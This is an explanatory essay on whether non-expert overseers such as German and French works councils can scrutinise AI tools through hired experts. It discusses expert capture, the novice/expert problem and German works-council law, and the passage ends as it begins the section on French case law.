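# Lay overseers and hired technical experts: can non-experts scrutinize AI systems through advisers?

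## Why a non-expert who hires an expert may still not be in control

Many people with a formal say over AI systems have no training in how those systems work. Jurors decide whether driver-assistance software contributed to a fatal crash, employees' representatives respond to software that sets shifts or ranks staff, and citizens' assemblies advise governments on AI policy. Few of them could examine an AI system on their own, so they rely on specialists. Courts and regulators have long done the same in other technical matters, where there has always been a worry that the specialist, or whoever pays the specialist, may end up making the decision.

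Suppose a hospital wants to introduce an AI tool that drafts the weekly rota from forecasts of patient numbers. Its works council, an elected employee body with legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes a veto, consists mostly of nurses and clerks. Management gives the council forty pages from the vendor, including a forecasting error, a fairness score and an assurance that the tool complies with working-time law. The members know things the vendor doesn't, such as which wards struggle when two junior nurses share a night. But they can't tell whether the forecasting error is large, whether the score measures anything they would call fairness, or whether the tool will perform as well in flu season as it did in the vendor's tests. So they bring in a data scientist, who reports after three weeks that the tool is acceptable with two technical changes, and the council votes to accept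 it.

The council here is a *lay overseer*, a person or body with a recognised role in judging an AI system but without the technical training to examine it unaided. The data scientist is a *hired expert*, a specialist paid to examine a system or explain it to a lay overseer, regardless of who chooses and pays them. *Access* means what the expert may see and test: documents, data, logs, the running system and staff. *Expert capture* occurs when the interests or framing of the expert, or of whoever pays the expert, determine what the lay overseer was supposed to decide. This can happen even when the advice is good. The data scientist may be right about the tool, and the council may still have voted on a question that somebody else had already answered. A council can also follow its expert on every point and remain in control, as long as it understood the choice and could have refused.

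### Three routes to capture

The most familiar reason is that the expert's loyalties may lie elsewhere. An expert depends on fees, hopes for repeat business and has a career to protect, and any of these can give someone influence over the findings. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, quotes the US Supreme Court's remark of 1858 that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount". These pressures can bias even an expert who is sincere. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), describes a witness whom defendants regularly hire in one type of civil suit. Her reputation as a defence witness depends on how strongly she testifies in the current case, and that can distort her honest opinion.

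Goldman also cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs, so the figures don't measure how far money changes a given expert's mind. A lay reader should discount the favourable reports whatever the cause of the gap.

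An expert with no stake in the outcome can still take over the decision by settling which questions count as technical. The vendor's fairness score might compare how many nights each nurse works. The council might prefer to count nights per contracted hour, or to give fewer nights to parents of small children, and data science cannot show which is right. If the data scientist picks a measure and reports only that the tool passes, the members never learn that they had a choice. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson 2011) argues that value judgments have a proper place in applied science and that scientists have no special expertise in them.

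Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, finds the same pattern in government. When officials adopt an apparently innocuous method, such as a model that scores families for risk, they also adopt a view about which kinds of family are dangerous. Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for the standards bodies and professional communities in which specialists settle political disagreements by agreed methods. Lay people sometimes notice such influence. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that some members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, an assembly of 150 people chosen by lot, felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the advice went against the citizens' priorities.

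A lay body is dependent on its expert when it can't act or object without them. Dependence is harder to spot because it can exist even when the expert is honest and explains every choice. Without the data scientist, the nurses can't phrase a follow-up question to the vendor, tell whether the reply is evasive, or check whether the vendor made the two changes. When the data scientist's contract ends, the council loses most of its ability to disagree, although the vendor may go on updating the tool for years. Whoever controls the expert's budget, timetable or access therefore has some control over whether the council can object.

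### How a novice can judge an expert

All three routes would matter less if lay people could tell good experts from bad ones. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that they can't, because a layperson lacks the expert's reasons and so must rely on the expert blindly. Goldman wrote his paper partly to answer Hardwig. He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. She has no opinion in their field that she trusts, and no time to become an expert herself. She lacks the reasons each expert has for the conclusion, but she may have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could give her such reasons.

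A non-expert can listen to experts argue, but much of what they say is "esoteric", Goldman's term for claims that a novice can't check from what she knows. She can still watch how the exchange goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first knows more, but it is weak, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than a hesitant authority. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

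She can also count how many other experts agree. Here Goldman uses some probability theory. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, *X* the event that the first expert believes it, and *Y* the event that the second does. The strength of their joint support for *H* is

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\,\text{not }H)}$$

The first fraction gives the evidential weight of the first expert's opinion alone. If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when *H* is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals one and the second opinion adds nothing. The same is true of any number of experts who follow the first in this way. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently, or if the second would have caught the first's mistake. Levy objects that scientists properly rely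 on one another all the time, and that telling healthy reliance from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field.

Credentials and the ratings of other specialists have a similar weakness, because the novice must decide whose ratings to trust. They also don't help the novice choose between experts when both sides have good ones. Levy cites Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who used his standing to support campaigns to create doubt about settled science.

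Evidence about experts' interests is often the easiest for a non-expert to get. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, the non-expert should prefer the other. This comparison doesn't help when both have such a reason, and the problem is harder to notice when a whole profession shares one. For example, if every consultant who can test shift-scheduling software also hopes to sell services to hospitals, a hospital's works council gains little by comparing them.

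Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A claim that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Only an astronomer can say today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if the novice never learns what. Similarly, if an adviser tells the council in May that the rota tool will leave the children's ward short of staff in August, any nurse can check then whether the adviser was right.

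Judging experts by their track records still has severe limits. A juror can't research the past performance of the witnesses she hears. Some successes are also much easier to see than others. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work well are evidence that a car mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. An adviser's claim that AI systems are safe is similarly hard to check. If the harm is rare, or falls on people who never find out why they got the worst shifts, years can pass without anyone learning whether the adviser was right.

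Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Even that may be too optimistic for many lay overseers, because his novice has two experts to compare. A council with one data scientist and a vendor's brochure has much less evidence to work with.

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer had reached a bleaker view in a 1998 article on scientific testimony in court, which Dillon (2018) explains in *Expertise on Trial*. Under a standard Brewer calls intellectual due process, a verdict is legitimate only if the reasoning behind it was not arbitrary. Nobody would accept a court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red, even though the coin would often be right. A juror facing two scientists can't assess their substantive arguments. She can look for plain breaches of logic, but few scientific errors show up that way. A confident manner has no particular connection with truth. To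 rely on credentials, she would also have to judge whoever granted them, and opposing experts often have equally good credentials. Brewer concludes that when the experts are sincere and about equally credentialed, a lay judge will on average do no better than chance.

Dillon largely accepts this diagnosis and adds evidence about judges. In one survey of 400 US state judges, 88% called falsifiability a useful test of scientific evidence, but only 6% showed that they clearly understood it. Brewer proposes that the person with legal authority also have scientific training. Dillon replies that a judge would then need training in every science, and proposes instead that courts employ staff scientists with power to decide some scientific questions before trial. Either remedy might suit a court, but not a works council, whose members hold their seats because colleagues elected them. Giving the decision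 to trained staff would remove the lay judgment that the council exists to provide.

Anderson offers the best reply to this kind of scepticism. She argues that lay people seldom need to judge the science itself, because they can
judge whether the speakers have relevant expertise, are honest, and answer objections. She gives the example of a critic of evolution who asserts that no transitional fossils exist. When a palaeontologist lists a series of them leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales, the critic repeats the original claim word for word. An observer who knows no anatomy can see that the critic has not answered the objection. Anderson also counts refusing to share data or methods without good reason as a warning sign that people can recognise without knowing the science.

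Her argument works best for climate change, the case she chose, where thousands of scientists have published and a simple web search shows the consensus. She advises lay people to suspend judgment until a consensus exists. That is little help to the nurses, because perhaps only one outsider has ever examined their rota tool and the council must answer by a set date. Her tests of conduct still apply. The council can ask the vendor for the error rate on night shifts and see whether the vendor gives a figure or another general statement about accuracy.

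Levy doubts that even this gets a novice very far. Sophisticated impostors also respond to objections, found institutes and award each other prizes. On his account, people on every side of a dispute already use Goldman's criteria, and in doing so they extend their existing trust to new people and claims. Those who start out trusting the wrong sources end up further wrong. His argument is strongest for long public controversies where one side has had the money and time to imitate expertise, and a quarrel over one hospital's software is seldom like that. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, gives Brewer the more modest answer that no single criterion works every time and the reliability of testimony has to be judged case by case. That seems right, and experiments on jurors and on debate can still show how well lay people actually do. Levy's point that it matters whom people trust at the start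 also still holds. A council that can begin with an adviser it has good reason to trust is much better off than one that must pick from a list the vendor supplies.

### What a slanted adviser is worth

A lay overseer will often know or suspect that its adviser favors one side. A worked example shows when the advice can still be useful.

Suppose that one system in five is unsafe. An independent adviser says "safe" of 95% of the safe systems and, because testing is difficult, of 30% of the unsafe ones as well. A slanted adviser, who leans toward approval, says "safe" of 99% of the safe systems and 70% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 800 are safe and 200 are not, which gives these results:

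| | Independent adviser | Slanted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Says "safe" | 820 times (60 of them unsafe) | 932 times (140 of them unsafe) |
| Chance the system is unsafe after "safe" | about 7% | about 15% |
| Says "unsafe" | 180 times (140 of them unsafe) | 68 times (60 of them unsafe) |
| Chance the system is unsafe after "unsafe" | about 78% | about 88% |

Before hearing any advice, the council should put the risk at 20%. Reassurance from the slanted adviser lowers that only to 15%, so it is weak evidence of safety. An alarm from the same adviser is stronger evidence of danger than an alarm from the independent one, because an adviser so inclined to approve rarely objects without cause. The political scientist Randall Calvert built a model of political advice around this effect in *The value of biased information* (1985). *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied it to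 foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's warning cannot.

Whether a council should want the slanted adviser depends on how much risk it will accept. If it accepts tools only when the risk is below 10%, the slanted adviser is useless to it, because the risk stays above 10% whatever the adviser says. It could, however, approve a tool that the independent adviser called safe. If the council is so keen on a tool that only a risk above 80% would stop it, the slanted adviser is more useful, because that adviser's alarm puts the risk above 80% and the independent adviser's leaves it just short. Most bodies with a duty to protect employees or the public are presumably closer to the cautious end. For them, the slanted adviser has the further drawback of catching only 60 of the 200 unsafe systems, compared with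 140 for the independent one.

All of this assumes that the council knows about the slant. If it mistakes the slanted adviser for an independent one, it will think the risk after the adviser says "safe" is 7% when the real figure is twice that. In practice, a works council doesn't know its adviser's error rates. It can usually learn, at most, who paid the adviser and how often that adviser has objected.

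A second opinion can help substantially. If another independent adviser with the same error rates tests the system separately and also says "safe", the risk falls from 7% to just over 2%. If the second adviser only reads the first one's report and agrees, the risk stays at 7%, as Goldman's formula implies. Adding advisers can also change how the existing ones behave, which fixed percentages leave out. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful.

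### Who should do the overseeing

These difficulties might suggest that experts should oversee AI themselves. Ter-Minassian sets out the case for this, drawing partly on the physicist Étienne Klein. Scientific claims have to be tested, and a majority vote can't make them true. Good science gives trained judgment more weight, whereas democracy gives everyone an equal voice. Members of the public often misread the normal uncertainty of research, and much of what they hear about AI exaggerates either its threat or its promise. AI also develops faster than assemblies can deliberate, and some high-stakes decisions need an informed answer at once.

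The democratic case for lay oversight is that people should have a say in decisions about their work, health or benefits. Ter-Minassian adds that specialists acting alone tend to overlook social consequences, and that public participation can dilute the influence of companies that profit from AI. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that the public should also be able to ask whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection, which technical standards usually don't cover. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers the objection that ordinary people know too little by pointing out that deliberative bodies can hear expert testimony, but warns that the experts can capture the body if there are no competing experts.

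Both cases draw on the COVID-19 lockdowns. Ter-Minassian cites them as an example of epidemiologists' knowledge rightly overriding public opinion. Levy cites them as an example of experts disagreeing about whose field was relevant, with economists accusing epidemiologists of ignoring indirect damage to health. Somebody had to decide how much weight each field deserved, and no epidemiological study could settle that. Expert rule doesn't end capture either. Dillon notes that critics of specialist courts consider them unusually open to it and able to hide their biases behind jargon. The argument for experts is very strong on whether the rota tool's forecasts are accurate, but much weaker on whether nurses should accept a worse rota so that the hospital can save money.

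How exposed a lay overseer is to capture depends largely on the answers to five questions.

1. **Who chooses the expert?** If Levy is right that people extend trust they already have, a council that picks its own adviser starts from a better place than one that accepts management's.
2. **Who pays?** This covers the present fee and also the next contract. An employer can pay the bill without gaining much hold over the expert if the law fixes the fee and the council keeps the choice.
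3. **Who sets the question?** An expert with instructions to check legal compliance may do so perfectly and never mention that the tool gives the same six people every weekend.
4. **What access does the expert get?** Someone who sees only the vendor's documents can check them for consistency. Finding out how the tool treats part-time staff takes data, logs or the running system.
5. **What can the lay body do with the answer?** A works council with the power to withhold consent can make the vendor's cooperation a condition of its vote. If it may only comment, even an excellent report can end up in a drawer.

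## German works councils and their legal right to an AI expert

German works councils have strong rights on most of these questions. A council proposes its own expert, the employer pays, and the employer can't introduce many kinds of software until the council agrees. Since 2021 German law has also presumed that a council needs an expert whenever it has to assess AI. If even these councils remain dependent on the experts they hire, lay overseers with fewer rights are likely to do worse.

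The right exists only where employees have elected a council. About one eligible workplace in ten had a council in 2019, according to the federal government's bill for the 2021 reform, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit*. Those councils represented roughly 41% of employees in western Germany and 36% in eastern Germany.

### The rule before and after 2021

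Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act, the statute that governs works councils, let councils call in experts long before AI became a concern. The council had to need the expert to do its job properly, and it had to agree with the employer on the engagement.

The courts read the first condition strictly. A council had to try cheaper sources, including specialist literature and the firm's own staff, before it could insist on an outsider. Section 80(2), in the text published by Haufe, obliges the employer to provide knowledgeable employees as informants and to consider the council's suggestions about whom to provide. Under the courts' reading, the hospital's council would have had to question the IT department about the rota tool first. The IT staff may know the tool well, but they work for the management that wants to buy it.

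Since the 2021 reform, the law has treated an expert as necessary when a council must assess the introduction or use of AI to carry out its duties. The same applies if the employer and the council agree on a standing expert for AI matters. The government argued that involving councils early would strengthen employees' trust in AI and their acceptance of it, which it considered a precondition for introducing AI successfully. It therefore wanted the expert both to help introduce AI into the workplace and to help councils control it.

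An employer can no longer refuse a works council's request for an AI expert by arguing that its own staff could explain the system, that the system is simple, or that the council already knows enough. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from Südwesttextil, the employers' association of the south-west German textile and clothing industry, objects to this restriction.

Law professor Benecke (2026) explains in a lecture on reforming the Act, *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG*, that a council no longer has to prove that an AI expert is necessary but must still reach an agreement with the employer. She adds that a council can't force the employer to accept a standing expert. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) therefore overstate the change in *Human-centered AI through employee participation* when they write that councils can now consult an AI expert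 without management's permission.

### How a council gets its expert

In the hospital, the council would pass a resolution that names the data scientist, describes the task and estimates the hours and the fee. It would then ask management to agree to the person, the cost and the scope. If management refused, the council could ask the labour court to replace management's consent. Once the terms were settled, the data scientist would examine the tool and report to the council. The members would then negotiate with management themselves.

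A recent case about pay shows how difficult this route can be without the AI presumption. Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026), published by a Cologne law firm, describes a dispute at a biotechnology company site with about 600 employees. The company hired consultants to design a new pay structure, and they wrote and graded 320 job profiles, 85 of them relevant to the site. After months of meetings and a three-day training course, the works council broke off talks in March 2024 and resolved to hire its own expert to draw up a different structure. It expected the work to take 16 hours and cost about 4,500 euros.

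The employer refused, and the council lost in the labour court in Rostock. On 25 November 2025, about twenty months after the first resolution, the regional labour court of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern dismissed the council's appeal. The judges held that the council knew the jobs at the site well enough to check the profiles and to bring its own ideas into the talks. They also held that an expert's task is to supply knowledge the council lacks on specific, current questions, and that an expert may not negotiate with the employer on the council's behalf.

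Loschelder concludes from the case that employers may refer a council to in-house informants first, and that the council can't reject them all simply for being on the employer's side. This is hard to reconcile with the facts of the case. The employer had needed a consultancy to build the pay structure, while the council had to judge the consultancy's work with what it already knew and what the company told it. Still, the court had a reasonable point about the members' own knowledge, since they had watched colleagues work and could compare a job profile with the job itself.

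If the company had been introducing AI to grade the jobs, the council would not have had to prove that it lacked knowledge. But it could still have spent months arguing over which expert to hire, for how many hours and at what fee. The company could also have denied that the software was AI, since the Act doesn't define the term.

The fee matters because it limits what an expert can examine. The government's cost estimate for the reform assumed that a council would use its AI expert for one day, at 833 euros including VAT. Some labour lawyers treat that sum as a benchmark and expect a council to justify anything above it in detail. At the hourly rate in the pay case, 833 euros would buy about three hours. The data scientist at the hospital took three weeks, which would cost about 12,500 euros even at the government's daily rate. In one day, an expert can read forty pages from a vendor and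 list the questions they leave open, but is very unlikely to have time to obtain shift data and test how the tool treats part-time nurses.

An employer that pays for the expert keeps some influence over the result. Management might object to a data scientist with a reputation for finding problems and accept one who usually recommends approval. It could also agree to a review of the documents but refuse to pay for testing. A court can overrule management, but few councils will want to litigate for a year over a consultant. Much depends on whether the employer can tolerate a delay too.

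### What gives the advice force

For many AI systems, the employer can't decide alone, because section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives councils co-determination over technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Südwesttextil explains that the Federal Labour Court has held since 1975 that any device capable of such monitoring counts as intended for it, whatever the employer plans. A rota tool that stores who turns down extra shifts would qualify even if no manager looked at the records. The same section covers the start and end of daily working hours, so the hospital's council also has a say over the rota itself.

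If the two sides can't agree on such a system, either can call a conciliation board, a panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's ruling replaces their agreement. A council therefore can't block a system indefinitely, but it can delay it and has a fair chance of getting conditions attached. This gives management a reason to settle disputes over the expert quickly, since two months spent arguing about the data scientist's fee would also delay its own project. French works councils, by comparison, have a right to be consulted but no general veto.

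Suppose the data scientist finds that the rota tool records how quickly each nurse replies to a request for an extra shift, which the nurses couldn't have discovered on their own. The law lets the council refuse to sign any agreement that doesn't bar managers from seeing those times.

The council has less power to act on other findings. Section 87 covers matters such as the system's purpose, the collection of employees' data, and the use of the system to check performance, but Benecke notes that it gives a council no say over whether the employer uses AI or which supplier it chooses. If the data scientist reports that a rival product forecasts patient numbers much better, the council can only try to persuade management to switch. Some systems fall outside the section altogether. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court found no co-determination right where employees used ChatGPT in a web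 browser through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did. Südwesttextil itself accepts that the facts were too unusual for the ruling to apply generally.

The law may influence what experts look for. A council has most power over monitoring, so an expert who wants to be useful has good reason to concentrate on it. Haipeter and colleagues summarise research on wearable devices and digital assistance systems in factories and warehouses that fits this pattern. Councils there negotiated limits on using data to check performance, and in return they accepted the employer's efficiency drive as the basis for compromise. Employees may have cared just as much about a faster pace of work or losing the interesting parts of their jobs. If so, the statute, rather than the expert or whoever paid the expert, would have narrowed the question before the expert arrived.

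### What the surveys show

Two surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin, show how often councils use these rights. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, reports on telephone interviews conducted between December 2023 and April 2024 with managers at 385 firms and the works councils at 224 of them. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, repeated the survey in 2025 with 440 firms and 233 councils, and interviewed 160 of the original firms again.

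Every firm in the samples had a works council and at least 50 employees, and all were in industries where AI seemed particularly promising. Larger firms were deliberately over-represented. The results therefore describe the councils most likely to encounter AI and to have the resources to deal with it, and other councils are probably less equipped to do so.

| Share of councils that reported each of these | 2024 | 2025 |
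|---|---|---|
| They had used the 2021 right to an AI expert | 16% | 17% |
| They had enough advice from outside experts | 47% | 33% |
| They were building AI competence through outside advice | 12% | 26% |
| They had enough information from management | 25% | 37% |
| They had enough training courses on offer | 42% | 57% |
| They disagreed with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| They had an agreement specifically about AI | 2% | 13% |

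Few councils have used the right, and the share barely changed between the two surveys, even as the share of firms with at least one AI application in regular use rose from 50% to 62%. Krzywdzinski counted 24 councils that had used the right, or 16% of the 149 councils in firms with AI but only 11% of all 224.

The share of councils with enough outside advice fell by 14 percentage points, while the share using it to build up their knowledge more than doubled. Both changes are too large to put down to chance. They can both be true because the interviewers asked two different questions. They asked only councils in firms that used AI whether they had enough advice from outside experts to understand AI technologies and their effects. They seem to have asked all the councils what they were doing to build competence in AI, with outside advice as one possible answer. A council that had paid for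 its first half-day with a consultant would count as using outside advice, and might well say that it needed much more.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest a similar possible explanation. As firms introduce more AI, councils may need advice about particular systems and get little help from general introductions, which training courses may already cover. The rest of their data fits this reasonably well. Councils were more satisfied with training and with the information they got from management, so outside advice was the exception. The fall also appears among the firms interviewed in both years, so a change in the sample is unlikely to have caused it. Alternatively, firms new to AI may have pulled the figure down because their councils had only just started looking for help.

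Employers found advisers more easily in the same year that works councils felt a greater shortage of them. Among firms that used AI, the share whose managers found it difficult to bring in suitable outside advice fell from 23% to 17%. In 2025, 37% of these firms worked closely with consultancies and 61% with specialist software companies.

Much of the growth in outside advice also seems to have happened without the use of the 2021 right. In the first survey, 11% of all councils had used the right and 12% were building competence through outside advice, so these could have been almost the same councils. By 2025, 26% were getting outside advice and 17% had used the right. If the 17% is a share of all councils, at least a third of those getting outside advice must have got it some other way. If it is a share only of councils in firms with AI, the proportion is about half. Some of that advice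 may have come from unions and some from consultants the employer had already hired. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack don't report who chose or paid the advisers, which is the most important information for assessing expert capture.

In the 2024 survey, 61% of the councils that management regularly involved in introducing new technology had enough outside advice, compared with 36% of the others. Only 19% of the involved councils disagreed with management about when to bring in outside expertise, compared with 52% of the others. These figures suggest that councils still get advice more easily when the employer is willing, even though a legal right ought to help most when the employer is uncooperative. However, willing employers also tend to be larger firms, whose councils usually have more resources.

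Disagreements about what counts as AI may come partly from the right itself. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack point out that employers can be obliged to pay for an expert when a system is labelled AI, which gives the two sides a reason to define the term differently. Haipeter and colleagues cite conflicts in which employers wanted to limit the term to self-learning systems, and so to limit the council's rights. The increase from 22% to 28% is weak evidence of a trend, because each survey included so few councils that a six-point difference could easily be chance. Krzywdzinski had also originally given the 2024 figure as 19%.

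The evidence for a rise in agreements about AI is stronger. Four councils reported one in the first survey and 31 in the second. Among the firms interviewed twice, the number rose from 2 to 12. Neither report compares councils that used an expert with councils that did not, so the surveys can't show whether experts helped bring about these agreements or made them stricter.

### Deutsche Telekom, a council with its own expertise

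A council that hires an expert for a day loses access to that expertise when the expert leaves. Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, has tried to solve this by building expertise into the council's permanent work. Haipeter and colleagues used documents and interviews with council members to study its group works council, which represents employees across the whole corporation.

The group works council has 27 members. Its IT committee consists of four of them and other councillors from around the company who know IT well. In October 2022 the council and management signed the AI Manifesto, an agreement that bars AI from making personnel decisions and from analysing employees' emotions. The agreement also set up a joint expert group that receives the results of system tests and helps to develop the methods for assessing risk. The company must tell the council early on what data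 a system uses and how it plans to check the system's quality in operation. If the council suspects that someone is using a system in breach of the agreement, it can demand an unscheduled check. It can still call in outside experts under section 80(3).

For each new system, management informs the council and they draw up a profile together. The council then places the system on one of five levels of possible harm. At the lowest level, the existing IT agreement is enough and the council closes the profile. At the second, management must meet transparency duties and assess the risks, and parts of the IT agreement may need renegotiating. The third and fourth levels cover systems that might use sensors to record how employees behave, and these need approval in advance or face a ban. The council rejects systems at the highest level, such as those that could monitor performance with consequences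 for pay. It can partly lift the rejection if an evaluation shows the system is technically incapable of this.

This arrangement deals with dependence better than a single engagement. The IT committee remembers earlier systems, can ask management follow-up questions, and can review a system again after an update. Management also benefits because the council no longer negotiates a separate agreement for every tool and new systems go live sooner.

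It also gives a lot of power to whoever does the classifying. Once a system is put on the lowest level, the council has no further reason to look at it, though a local councillor in a call centre might see a problem that the committee's profile doesn't cover. Haipeter and colleagues point out that, as knowledge gathers at the top, the group council also has to explain and defend its compromises to nearly a thousand local councillors. For them, the IT committee is a body of experts whose work they can't easily check. They do at least elect colleagues to the bodies above them, whereas they don't elect consultants.

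Council members told the researchers that they had rarely needed their veto, and often only because of a misunderstanding. Management may drop or change doubtful systems before the council has to refuse them, but it is equally possible that years of cooperation have made the council reluctant to refuse. The members still considered active control of the process important. But Haipeter and colleagues don't describe any system that changed because of the council's work, and they write that the new rules were still in a learning phase. Three of the four authors work at an office run jointly by Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, so they probably have some sympathy for strong works councils.

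Few councils could copy Telekom's model in full. Telekom had more than 90,000 employees in Germany, and nearly 80% of its workforce belonged to a union. The company also develops AI itself, whereas a hospital buys from a vendor that has no obligations to the works council. Smaller councils can still use some of the results. The same joint office, the Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM, offers the *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, an annotated model agreement on AI that uses Telekom as its practical example. The agreement gives a council a starting draft, but it doesn't show whether the nurses' rota tool works.

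### Who the experts are

Councils often find their advisers through the labour movement. For *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (2023), Köhne, von Richthofen and Send held a workshop in January 2022 with 26 works councillors and union officials. The participants valued outside experts but had trouble finding suitable ones. They said unions put councils in touch with experts and supply draft wording for agreements. The researchers had also interviewed former works councillors who now advise councils on AI for a living. Most of the workshop's participants belonged to an IG Metall network on AI and automation, so councils without union contacts may find advisers differently. At Siemens, according to Haipeter and colleagues, a team of IG Metall experts supported the group works council.

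An adviser with union ties probably leans towards the employees' side, or towards the union's idea of what employees want. The council usually knows about these ties, so it can allow for the bias. This reverses the earlier example of the slanted adviser. If an adviser inclined to object calls the rota tool harmless, the nurses have good reason to believe it, but they should ask for more detail if the same adviser warns against it.

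Former councillors also understand shift work and have negotiated with employers, so they are less likely to mistake a choice about fairness for a technical matter. But they may be less able to test a forecasting model. A data scientist is likely to have the opposite strengths, and a budget of 833 euros won't pay for both.

Union ties also don't remove an adviser's interest in being hired again. An adviser who works mainly for councils depends on their goodwill and may hesitate to tell a council that its fears are groundless. The same adviser needs employers to approve the engagement, and an employer that remembers a hostile report can make the next engagement difficult. These opposing pressures may keep some advisers honest, but they may also produce reports with a few moderate criticisms that both sides can accept.

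The best evidence that advice changes anything comes from "Arbeit 2020", a union project on digital technology in general. According to Haipeter and colleagues, outside consultants and union officials ran up to ten workshops at each participating workplace. They mapped its digital systems with employees, identified the most important problems and prepared the works council to negotiate. Nearly 100 companies took part, but councils and managers reached only about 20 agreements. Most of these gave the council procedural rights, such as a role in future projects. Some workplaces may have improved a system without signing an agreement. Neither this account nor the Weizenbaum surveys trace a change in a specific AI system to an expert's report.

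### The dispute over repeal

In November 2025, Südwesttextil called for the repeal of both sentences that the 2021 reform had added to section 80(3). It mainly argues that the law has no good reason to treat AI differently from other software, since nothing shows that software containing AI is always more complex. Even one small AI feature in a program triggers the presumption. For other software, a council must first ask in-house specialists and read up on the subject. Südwesttextil thinks councils can handle simple AI systems the same way, particularly after all the IT training their members have had. It adds that experts can be expensive and that such rules hit small and medium-sized firms hardest, because they have no large legal departments.

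The association is right that "AI" is a poor measure of difficulty. A council may need no expert to assess a spam filter but badly need one for a conventional payroll system with thousands of hand-written rules. But the association's remedy runs into the problem that Goldman's novice faces, because a council without technical knowledge often can't tell a simple system from one that only looks simple. Under the old rule, the council would have to ask the employer's own specialists, and then perhaps persuade a court that their answers had not been enough.

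The argument about cost is weaker. Südwesttextil gives no figures, and the Weizenbaum surveys found that only about one council in six had used the right. The federal government had estimated that this right and two other measures in the reform would together cost businesses about 4 million euros a year. That estimate may be far too low if experts need more than a day. The surveys also left out firms with fewer than 50 employees, which would find an expensive report hardest to afford. But neither point suggests that experts for works councils are a large burden on German industry as a whole.

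The association also wants to narrow section 87(1) no. 6 to cover only devices the employer actually uses to monitor employees, and only where these intrude considerably more than a human supervisor would. It argues that almost all software will soon contain AI and process what users type, leaving councils with hundreds of systems to negotiate. That is a real problem, and Telekom's profiles are one answer to it. But together the two proposals would weaken councils. The hospital's council would have to prove that it needed the data scientist. Before it could demand limits on monitoring, it would also have to show that management was actually using the rota tool to watch staff, which is the kind of fact a council needs an expert to establish.

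Unions start from the risks to employees. IG Metall accepts that German industry needs AI but insists that firms regulate it carefully and introduce it only with co-determination. It warns against systems that discriminate in hiring, monitor staff or add to their workload. On this view, co-determination depends partly on experts, because a council can't bargain over risks it doesn't understand. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, also wants to go further than the present law. In *Drucksache 239/25 (Beschluss)* (2025), it said that the Works Constitution Act was no longer adequate for present conditions and called the 2021 reform a first step.

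Benecke agrees with the employers that nobody knows exactly which systems count as AI, but she draws the opposite conclusion. She would prefer to presume that an expert is necessary in every matter under section 87(1) no. 6, as an earlier draft of the 2021 reform had planned. When a works council asked for an expert, it and the employer would then have no reason to argue over whether the system counts as AI, because the same rule would cover a payroll system and a chatbot. She also favours wider use of standing experts, who could follow a system through its updates.

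Her proposal answers the objection about unequal treatment better than repeal does, at least for anyone who thinks councils should be able to check what employers tell them. It would cost employers more because it covers far more software. The council and the employer would still have to agree on which expert to hire and the fee.

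## French works councils: court orders that suspend AI tools, and the dispute over paying experts

French works councils have much less power over AI than German ones. The *comité social et économique* (CSE), the body French employees elect to represent them, can only give an opinion, which the employer may ignore. It can't refuse a tool or take a dispute to a conciliation board. But French courts have ordered companies to suspend AI tools in at least five cases since February 2025, each time because the company hadn't waited for its council's opinion.

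### What a council can ask for

In a company with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the works council (CSE) before introducing new technology. The employer can't carry out the project during the consultation, according to *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a note on recent case law by the law firm Flichy Grangé. The employer must also give the council precise written information, enough time to study it and a reasoned reply to its comments.

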